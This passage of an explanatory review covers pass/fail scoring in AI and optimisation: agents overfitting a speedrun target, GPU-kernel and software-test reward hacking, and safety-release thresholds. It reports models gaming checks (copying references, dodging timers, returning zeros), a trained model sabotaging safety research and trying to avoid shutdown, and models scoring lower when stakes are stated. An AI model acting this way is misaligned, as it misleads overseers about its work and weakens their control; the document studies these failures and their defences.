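The same pressure affects the training schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the weights, normally falls toward zero by the end of training, and the loss usually drops with it. In one case, Prime Intellect's agents set a schedule of 3,050 steps, and the loss crossed the target of 3.28 at step 2,920. Finishing the schedule would probably have produced a better model, but the contest gives no credit for a loss below the target. The agents had found that stopping partway through a longer schedule was faster than completing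 a shorter one.

### When the lead depends on the test

The August study suggests how much the details of testing can affect the step count. The contest had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. That 40-step difference is two-thirds of the agents' 60-step lead over the human record in May.

The study fixed the number of runs and the seeds because agents in earlier experiments had exploited being able to choose how many runs to count. An agent that checks the average after every run and stops as soon as it passes has several chances to pass by luck. Fixed seeds don't completely solve the problem, since an agent can still submit many slightly different recipes and keep the one that happens to score well on those seeds.

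Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result across 153 runs with 18 models, at 2,726 steps. A human entrant had claimed 2,600, though the contest had not yet accepted that record. The weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad run, while the stronger ones tested borderline ideas on three seeds and saved the full eight-run test for promising recipes. Noise can therefore cause good candidates to be rejected as well as bad ones to pass. The example with ten good candidates leaves this out because it assumes they always pass.

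To measure how much of agents' apparent progress was real, METR (2026) ran six models on the version of the speedrun that counts seconds, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to find improvements, but these vanished when METR reran the final programs. An agent that times many variants and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if none of them is better than the original.

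Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found real savings of about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that around 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Opus 4.8 also kept training past the end of the schedule until the loss reached the 3.28 target, and GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer rejected both changes as brittle because they were too closely fitted to that target, but noted that stopping some updates late in training can be a reasonable technique.

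Agents have also done more than fit the target. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Fable used a new technique to cut the record in a similar contest, for training an image classifier, from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. But the paper also found that some of Fable's apparent gains came from gaming the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work.

### Whether the gains carry over

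The speedrun's larger improvements do seem to work elsewhere. Muon, a training algorithm entrants invented for the contest, later helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest also has a second track, with a target loss of 2.92 and a model of 350 million parameters instead of 124 million. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the techniques from the small track and cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. That is a 12-fold speedup, compared with the 15-fold speedup entrants had by then achieved on the small model, so most of the gain carried over to a different target and model size.

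Jordan also scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the original GPT-2 of that size on a test of common-sense reasoning and cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* likewise finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger in the small model.

These results mostly concern early improvements, when entrants could still save minutes at a time, so they are weaker evidence about the last few percent, where fitting to the exact target matters most. The maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were mostly adjustments to settings and would be "less useful for helping out on other models". Rankings of training algorithms can also depend on the pass mark, as AlgoPerf's did. The best check on a late record would be racing it against its predecessors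 at several nearby targets.

### Feasibility rules in evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary search have dealt with strict pass marks for decades. Engineers often use this kind of search to design things that must meet a requirement, such as the lightest shelf that holds 100 kilograms. A plain pass-then-rank criterion gives the search no direction until something passes, because all the failures tie.

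In 2000, the engineer Kalyanmoy Deb proposed three rules for comparing two candidates:

- If only one meets the requirements, it wins.
- If both do, the one with the better objective wins.
- If neither does, the one that misses by less wins.

The last rule separates them from plain pass-then-rank. It leads the search toward passing designs, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. The table ranks three shelves under this and other rules.

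| Shelf | Holds | Weighs | Pass-then-rank | Deb's rules | Deb's rules, 2 kg shortfall allowed | Weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 kg | 9 kg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 99 kg | 5 kg | 2= | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 kg | 4 kg | 2= | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The main weakness of Deb's rules is that the search can converge too early. Suppose shelf A is the first to pass in a population of 100, and the search chooses each parent by comparing two randomly selected shelves. A wins every comparison with a shelf that fails. If its altered copies also pass, its descendants can make up about 92% of the population after eight generations. By then shelf B is probably gone, although with a little reinforcement it would have passed at not much more than half of A's weight.

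This loss matters because the best design can sit exactly at the pass mark. If making a shelf stronger always makes it heavier, the lightest passing shelf holds exactly 100 kilograms, and a search can approach that design from either side. Once any design passes, Deb's rules largely stop the search from approaching from below. They also make it hard to move between two separate groups of passing designs if every design between them fails. Deb also limited comparisons between passing designs to similar ones, which helps keep the population varied.

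Other researchers relaxed the gate during the search. In the epsilon-constrained method, which Tetsuyuki Takahama and Setsuko Sakai developed in the mid-2000s, a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$ counts as a pass. This is slack that shrinks over time. A typical schedule is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon(0)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^c,$$

where $t$ is the current generation and $T$ is the generation at which the requirement becomes strict. With $c = 5$, only about 3% of the allowance remains halfway to $T$. Shelf B can therefore survive the early generations and produce stronger descendants before the allowance runs out.

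Stochastic ranking, which Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao published in 2000, uses chance instead. The algorithm sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbors. If both pass, the one with the better objective value ranks higher. If either fails, the algorithm compares them by the objective with probability $P$, and otherwise by how far they miss the requirement. Runarsson and Yao used $P = 0.45$ on a set of 13 test problems. At that value, shelf B would beat shelf A in 45% of individual comparisons. Keeping $P$ below one-half gives the requirement more influence than the objective.

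Both methods need an extra setting, and a poor choice can keep the search among designs that never pass. But they relax the pass mark only during the search. The search can build on designs that fall just short, and the engineer can still require the final shelf to hold the full 100 kilograms.

### Preferring the smaller program

Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are computer programs. The programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing useful, a problem called bloat. In 2002, Sean Luke and Liviu Panait proposed choosing the smaller program when two are equally fit, a method they called lexicographic parsimony pressure.

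Breaking ties in fitness by choosing the smaller program works well when many programs have the same score, for example because each passes seven of ten tests. It has little effect when fitness is a continuous error, since different programs rarely have exactly the same error. To fix this, Luke and Panait sorted programs into buckets of similar fitness and treated all programs in a bucket as tied. Wider buckets favor small programs more strongly but ignore larger differences in fitness.

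A tiebreak that favors smaller programs can also help with what the gate fails to check. A program can pass a set of tests by storing the answers, but that often takes more code than a general rule. In 2017, Thomas Helmuth and colleagues removed pieces from evolved programs whenever doing so left their errors on the training tests unchanged. The shortened programs were more likely to work on new inputs. A tiebreak on speed has the opposite effect when bad candidates are faster. In general, a tiebreak favors false passes when having the property they lack would worsen their score on it.

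### Lexicase selection

Deb's rules always put the requirement before the objective. Lexicase selection has many criteria, usually one for each test, and puts them in a new random order every time it chooses a parent. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*, which applies the idea to breeding microbes, describes the procedure:

1. Start with the whole population and shuffle the tests.
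2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the next test, and continue in this way.
4. Stop when one candidate remains. If several remain after the last test, choose one at random.

Suppose three programs have these results on four tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Tests passed | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
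| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 | 2/3 |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 1/3 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 0 |

Test 1 never eliminates any program. If test 4 comes before tests 2 and 3, only program B remains. Otherwise A eventually wins. C never becomes a parent, because A passes every test C passes, plus one more. A rule that counted passes would rank B and C equally, but B is more valuable to the search because it is the only program that passes test 4. Combining parts of A and B might produce a program that passes every test.

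Lexicase selection does poorly on continuous errors because exact ties are rare. If the best error on the first test is 0.100, a program with an error of 0.101 is eliminated, even if it is far better on every other test. Selection usually ends after one test, so each parent is the program that best fits a single data point. When the task is to find a formula that fits 200 measurements, having the best fit to one of them is weak evidence that a program fits the other 199.

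Epsilon-lexicase selection, which dates from 2016, keeps every program whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It can set $\varepsilon$ automatically for each test from the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the population's errors from their own median. Suppose five programs have errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.40 and 2.00 on a test. The median is 0.15, and the distances from it are 0.05, 0.03, 0, 0.25 and 1.85. The median distance is 0.05, so any program with an error up to 0.15 survives. Ordinary lexicase selection would keep only the best program, but epsilon-lexicase keeps three and uses the next test to help choose between them.

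The allowance $\varepsilon$ also adapts during the search. It shrinks as the programs' errors become more alike, so the method can distinguish smaller improvements. A program that stays just inside the limit on one test has no lasting advantage, because the next selection may begin with a different test and the limits move as the population changes.

The method's developers tested it on real and artificial data against ordinary lexicase selection and other techniques, including one that balances a program's error against its age. Epsilon-lexicase selection with the automatic allowance produced the most accurate models across the problems tested and added negligible computing time. It also used more of the tests to choose each parent than ordinary lexicase selection did, which helps explain the improvement.

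## Passing without doing the task: GPU kernels and software tests

The clearest examples of false passes that retesting cannot catch come from language models that write GPU kernels.

In KernelBench, the benchmark behind most of this work, a model must write a faster replacement for a short program written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. Its 250 tasks are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. The checker runs the original and the replacement on five sets of random inputs of a fixed size. If the outputs agree closely enough, the benchmark times the replacement against the original.

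The outputs rarely agree exactly, because computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and a fast kernel usually changes the order. For an output $o$ and a reference value $r$, the check therefore requires

$$|o - r| \le a + b\,|r|,$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $b$ a relative one. KernelBench uses the same number for both. It was originally 0.01. A later version uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit ones.

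### One tolerance, both too loose and too strict

One task applies softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is about 0.0000025. A program that returns only zeros is off by about that much on each number, so it passes a tolerance of 0.0001 without calculating anything. A tolerance of 0.01 is looser still, at about 4,000 times the average correct output.

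In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an output of all zeros passes the correctness check on four of the first 60 tasks with 16-bit numbers and on two with 32-bit numbers. Two kernels in their results had exploited the softmax task, although nobody had trained the models on this score. One seemed to run 283 times as fast as the baseline but had written only 0.3% of its output. The other applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.74 was believable, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. Its typical error was about 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would have caught it, but that tolerance would still have let an output of all zeros pass.

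For other tasks, 0.0001 is too strict. When *KernelBench-Verified* lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on the single-operation tasks fell from 99% to 83%. The average speed of its correct kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, although no kernel had become faster. The stricter tolerance had excluded tasks that add up very many numbers, for which GPT-5.5's kernels were slow. If its kernels for the other 83 tasks stayed the same, the 16 excluded ones ran at about a sixth of PyTorch's speed on average.

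The excluded kernels were probably valid. Rounding error in a sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of terms, and the researchers estimate that it can reach 0.0006 when one large sum feeds into another. (Their figure for the basic rounding error is twice the correct one, but half of 0.0006 is still well above 0.0001.)

The average speed rose because it covered only kernels that passed. KernelBench's own score, fast<sub>p</sub>, cannot rise this way because it counts every failed task against the model.

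### What training and search found

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the intended task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Kevin* when they trained models to write GPU kernels. They gave a reward of 0 for a wrong kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often called or copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel.

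The researchers think this happened because the model was weak. A copy of the reference is correct and about as fast as the original, so it earns a reward of about 1.3. If the other 15 attempts in a group of 16 are genuine but fail, the copy gets the maximum advantage of +3.9. Switching to a model with 32 billion parameters helped, but that model sometimes rewrote only the easy steps of a task and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

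Hacks can also inflate the continuous score. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on speed and found that 82 of its 250 programs appeared faster than they were because they did some of their work outside what the timer measured. The average speedup fell from an apparent 18x to 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x, after the researchers corrected the timer and added other safeguards. Other programs made the task smaller or returned stored results from earlier inputs. Stored results should fail the correctness check, but a few were close enough to the right answer to pass.

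*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) identifies six kinds of hack. Some programs just called the standard operation. Others ran a kernel that copied a finished result, added zeros to it, or computed something the program never used. In the other two kinds, the program contained a real kernel but never ran it.

All six can produce the right output, so no tolerance would catch them. The gate checks only whether the output is right, but the researchers also wanted a new kernel to compute it. They added an automatic check that the program can reach its kernel, and had GPT-5 read the code for other tricks. With these defenses, training raised GPT-5's share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share of tasks on which it beat PyTorch's compiler from 14.8% to 21.8%. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also checks correctness first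 and penalizes programs that fall back on PyTorch.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Many false passes are ordinary bugs. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) audited 2,638 machine-written kernels from a public collection whose makers had already accepted and timed them. Its stricter check tests each kernel on other input sizes, extreme values and several number formats, and runs it repeatedly to see whether its output changes. KernelBench's original check accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter one rejected, or 56% of the total. The stricter check accepted only 14 that the original rejected.

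How serious this is depends partly on a single test. The auditors' main figure is that 39.5% of kernels had failures that would remain at any tolerance, but this falls to 8.7% without the test for NaNs and infinities. A NaN, short for "not a number", marks an invalid result, such as zero divided by zero. The auditors put NaNs and infinities into the inputs and checked whether they appeared in the same places as in PyTorch's output. Many kernels returned ordinary numbers instead, which could hide an error during training, but someone who never feeds a kernel such values would not notice.

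The share with any violation depends less on that test, falling from 62.1% to 42.9% without it. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 clearly broken and 8 wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and set 7 aside as outside the audit's scope. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't apply to all 1,487.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the checker rather than the models. They made 10,303 small changes to correct kernels, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and kept the 7,384 faults that at least one fair input could expose. KernelBench's original check missed 16.9% of these faults overall, including 8.7% of arithmetic faults and 78.6% of precision faults, such as storing a result in too few digits.

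More random inputs of the same kind would not help much, because for most tasks they all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, for example, only changes negative numbers, which it replaces with zero, so it has no effect on these inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's size, and that this kernel passed with a 374-fold speedup.

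The researchers added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. These tests and a faster, more realistic PyTorch baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. Across all the models tested, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models checked the code of these kernels and agreed on six suspected hacks, and the researchers confirmed four. One of the four used the wrong label for nearly every entry in a table. It passed because the task's only output was an average over about a billion random entries, and the wrong labels barely changed that average.

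### Better references and better inputs

A tolerance can be set relative to the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues divide the overall size of the error by the overall size of the correct output, and require the ratio to be below 2%. A program that returns zeros has an error of 100% on this measure, however small the correct values are. But when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the correct output is close to zero, and even a valid kernel can have a large relative error.

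In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) instead calculates a tolerance for each output number. The method computes the reference in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are tiny, and works out how far rounding at each step could move a valid kernel's result on the given input. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. It rejected no valid kernel in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs.

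The more precise reference matters because the usual one can be less accurate than the kernel. In one of Shi's examples, the 64-bit answer was 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but a check against PyTorch would reject the kernel because PyTorch's 16-bit calculation gave 0.0018158.

Shi's method takes more work than setting a tolerance because, for each operation, somebody has to write a reference that states where the program may round. Shi tested only 13 operations. The calculated limits also depend on the assumption that rounding errors tend to average out, except in a stricter mode.

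Some tasks have no fair reference answer. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks on which PyTorch's 32-bit output differs from its own 64-bit output by more than the benchmark's tolerance. On one of them, the difference is as much as 0.74.

Choosing better test inputs is a repair that takes less effort. Du and colleagues chose two inputs per task, which caught 94.8% of the faults not used to select them, compared with 82.9% for the five official inputs. But extreme inputs can cause a test to reject correct kernels. The researchers' reconstruction of a published method that uses very large and very small numbers did so 107 times.

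Developers can also weaken a gate themselves. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Loosening a tolerance is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to make a failing test pass.

### Limiting what a false pass can earn

Engineers can also reduce the reward for a false pass. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced raw speedup with four reward levels. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel takes at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin. Tehrani and colleagues instead used a smooth curve that flattens as speedup grows.

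The table compares these rewards, assuming for simplicity that ordinary and compiled PyTorch take the same time.

| Kernel | Raw speedup | Levels | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct, half as fast as PyTorch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Correct, 1.2 times as fast | 1.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 2 | 3 | 0.77 |
| False pass, apparently 283 times as fast | 283 | 3 | 1.00 |

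All three rewards put every accepted kernel ahead of every rejected one. But with raw speedup and group-relative advantages, a single false pass can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose the other 15 kernels are genuine and run between one and two times as fast as PyTorch. The false pass gets an advantage of about +3.9. A genuine kernel that is twice as fast as PyTorch gets −0.25, and one that only matches PyTorch gets −0.27. Training then discourages all 15 genuine kernels and hardly distinguishes between them. Levels and smooth curves prevent this, although the false pass still gets the highest reward.

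Dai and colleagues compared the levels with raw speedup as rewards. Both models solved nearly all the tasks, 98.8% with levels and 96.8% with raw speedup. But the model trained with levels beat PyTorch's compiler on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for the model trained with raw speedup. Its average speedup over the compiler was also higher, at 2.11 compared with 1.25. The average speedup is the better evidence because the levels directly reward beating the compiler. The researchers credit the levels with reducing the influence of outliers and easy tasks. They did not report whether the levels also reduced gaming.

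Another defense is to check unusually large speedups before accepting them. In the CUDA-L1 study, Li and colleagues repeated the timing on a second GPU whenever a speedup was more than threefold or more than twice the previous best, and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors but not a trick that works on every GPU. They also had another language model inspect the code when the reward jumped suspiciously, and they limited how far any reward could differ from the rest.

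A fixed limit on speedup would reject some real improvements. One CUDA-L1 kernel was 64 times as fast as the original because the original multiplied by a large matrix that was almost entirely zeros, and the kernel skipped the zeros.

A limit based on the hardware is safer. With 16-bit numbers, the softmax task has to read about 3.2 gigabytes and write the same amount. This takes about 4.3 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second that Agarwal and colleagues give for their GPU, so a program that finishes much faster must have skipped work or made the timer read too low. This limit would expose the kernel with a speedup of 283, but probably not the one with a speedup of 1.74.

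Sometimes the task itself is flawed. *KernelBench-Verified* removed three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. Those programs were correct, but they were not evidence of its ability to write kernels.

### How often models game software tests

Software tests have the same weakness, because a model can make a test pass without fixing the program. In its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR found that OpenAI's o3 did something like this in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a program run faster, the count was 39 of 128 attempts (30%), and on one of those tasks o3 gamed the score in every attempt. These are minimum rates, because METR may have missed some cases.

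METR attributes the difference to models being able to see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. METR also asked o3 ten times whether this behavior matched what the user wanted. It answered no every time, so misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain the behavior.

Counting hacks in this way requires somebody to judge each attempt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return one value while a test requires another. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so an honest model should score zero, and every pass means that a model gamed the tests.

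GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 54% in another. When the researchers let models stop and report a contradiction, GPT-5's pass rate on the second version fell to 9%. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but it also deprives an honest model of useful feedback. On a set of short programming problems, changing the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from more than half to about 1%.

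These rates come from 2025 models and do not measure how often models game ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is available. The large differences between conditions are more informative than any single percentage, because the same model may game a test often or hardly ever, depending on what it can see and what else it is allowed to do.

### What models learn beyond the trick

A model that learns to game a test might learn only a trick for that test, or it might become more willing to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks they knew allowed such cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training.

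The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a codebase for AI safety research, it tried to undermine the research 12% of the time.

After standard safety training on chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. Three other measures were more effective, including preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied.

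For the third measure, inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly all the tasks, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. According to the researchers, a model that cheats when it thinks cheating is wrong learns something general about its own character, while a model with permission learns only how to cheat. Anthropic has since used a mild form of this method to train Claude.

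The researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks where those tricks worked. The experiment therefore shows that gaming can spread to other behavior, but not how often it does in ordinary training. The inoculation result is also evidence that the scoring rule alone does not determine the spread, since only the instructions changed and the tests and rewards stayed the same.

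Gaming can spread to other misbehavior without a pass/fail reward. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about 1,000 examples of mostly harmless gaming, such as filling an answer with the keywords a grader counts. The trained model also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for instance by trying to avoid shutdown.

### How much pass/fail scoring explains

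Most of the kernel hacks would still work without a pass mark. A program that calls the PyTorch reference makes no error, so it would also get a perfect score on a continuous measure of accuracy. The ReLU shortcut also makes no error when every input is positive. Preventing these hacks requires testing with different inputs or inspecting the code.

A pass mark matters more when the output is slightly wrong. On the softmax task, a continuous score for relative error would rank a kernel that outputs zeros far below an accurate one. KernelBench passes both, then ranks the kernel that outputs zeros higher because it is faster. But a stricter pass mark removes only some false passes. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's check but failed the auditors' own. Switching to KernelBench's newer tolerances reduced that number to 1,263.

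Continuous scores can be gamed too. In CUDA-L1, 82 programs got false readings from a timer, which produces a continuous score. The RE-Bench tasks on which METR found the most gaming also have continuous scores. Partial credit has similar problems. When Baronio and colleagues gave some reward for kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. The brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests earned more partial credit than a more promising attempt.

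Pass/fail scoring may still make gaming easier to learn when honest success is rare. In the example with 15 honest failures and one copy of the reference, training discourages every honest attempt. If the honest attempts instead earned between 0 and 0.5 for progress, averaging 0.25, the copy would still earn the most. But the group's average would be about 0.32, so training would also encourage the honest attempts that scored above it. None of these studies trained the same model with both kinds of reward and counted how often it gamed them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

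## Safety tests with a pass mark

A false pass in a kernel benchmark mostly misleads the people who read the scores, but in a safety test it can lead a company to release a dangerous model to millions of users. The leading AI companies have therefore published frameworks for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. They compete on capability once their models meet that standard.

A model can usually pass in either of two ways. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons.

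The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser. It still links capability thresholds to protections, but it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy also requires reports on whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is closer to a weighted sum than to strict priority. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

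### Numbers and judgment

Most of the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, so someone has to judge how much help is significant. The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are the closest to numerical.

| Framework | Threshold for automating AI research | What crossing it triggers |
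|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and a risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI could improve itself without people, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
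| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security for the model's weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

Even the numerical thresholds require a lot of judgment. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain per year, the gain would have to be 81-fold. But the company first has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and then decide whether automation explains the difference. It can also count progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

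That last provision decided the matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in the safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend, but an outsider could not have worked out either from the numbers in the policy.

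Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also states its main claims in words, for example that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It notes that the company had recently updated two of its thresholds, for automating AI research and for novel weapons. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. A pass mark restrains a developer less if the developer can change it, although revising a badly drawn threshold is sensible.

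### How many trials a safety test needs

The reliability of safeguards is easier to measure. Suppose testers send a model $n$ harmful requests and pass it only if it refuses them all. If the model fails each request with independent probability $p$, its chance of passing is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row and a 5% chance of passing 300. So if a model passes 300 trials in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials with no failures is $3/n$.

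| True failure rate | Chance of passing 100 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A failure rate of 1% may still be far too high, because it means 10,000 failures in every million harmful requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

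Small tests also fail good models too often. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing the 300-trial test. If the testers instead allow up to two failures in 630 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate still passes only 5% of the time, but the model that fails once in 1,000 requests passes 97% of the time.

Testing several versions of a model quickly weakens the result. If a developer has five independent versions that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes a 100-trial test is

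$$1-(1-0.366)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

With 300 trials, the chance is still 22%. A new test of the winner would usually show that it had passed by luck, as is true whenever many candidates are tested.

All these figures assume that the test requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. Attackers also do not choose requests at random, and someone who finds one that works can keep using it.

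Another weakness of tests for dangerous capabilities is that models have scored lower when told that a high score has consequences.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

Philip Thomas and colleagues built a statistical safety test into machine learning itself in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called their methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and chooses a small probability of error $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must then satisfy

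$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A typical version works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the solution that performs best among those likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a cautious upper limit on $g$ for that solution.
4. If the limit is zero or below, return the solution. Otherwise return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable behavior.

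The search in step 2 tends to find solutions near the pass mark, many of which would narrowly fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a wider safety margin in the search than in the test. They tried the method on predicting students' grades without systematically favoring men or women, and on setting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. With little data, the algorithms often returned no solution. With more data, they found solutions that stayed within the limits, with slightly lower performance.

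The guarantee means that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution in at most 5% of runs, not that 95% of the solutions it returns are acceptable. If a task has no acceptable solution, for example, the algorithm can still return a solution in up to 5% of runs, and all of those solutions will be unacceptable.

The guarantee also covers only one use of the safety data. A team that gets "no solution found" will be tempted to adjust its method and try again. If it tests 20 unacceptable solutions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same data can be worse, because a team that has seen which cases caused the failure can fix those and leave similar ones broken. The safety data has then in effect become training data.

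Collecting fresh data for each attempt keeps each test valid, but a team that makes many attempts must also account for how many it makes. It can decide in advance to make at most 20 attempts and divide the 5% chance of error among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. For the test with no failures allowed, ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes only about 600 trials instead of 300. The team can even reuse the same 600 trials, provided that when a test fails, the team learns only that it failed.

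A developer that followed this approach strictly would have to accept "no solution found" as a possible result for a finished model. The mathematics cannot enforce this, and a developer that has spent heavily on training has a strong reason to try again.

### Training harmlessness first

A developer can also build strict priority into a model's training. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this with a method called Self-Priority Alignment, which puts harmlessness (or honesty) before helpfulness. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses the scores to write an improved answer. The researchers keep the results only if the improved answer beats all the others on both qualities and the scores don't vary too much. They then train the model to prefer the more harmless answer in each pair, or the more helpful one if the two are equally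 harmless.

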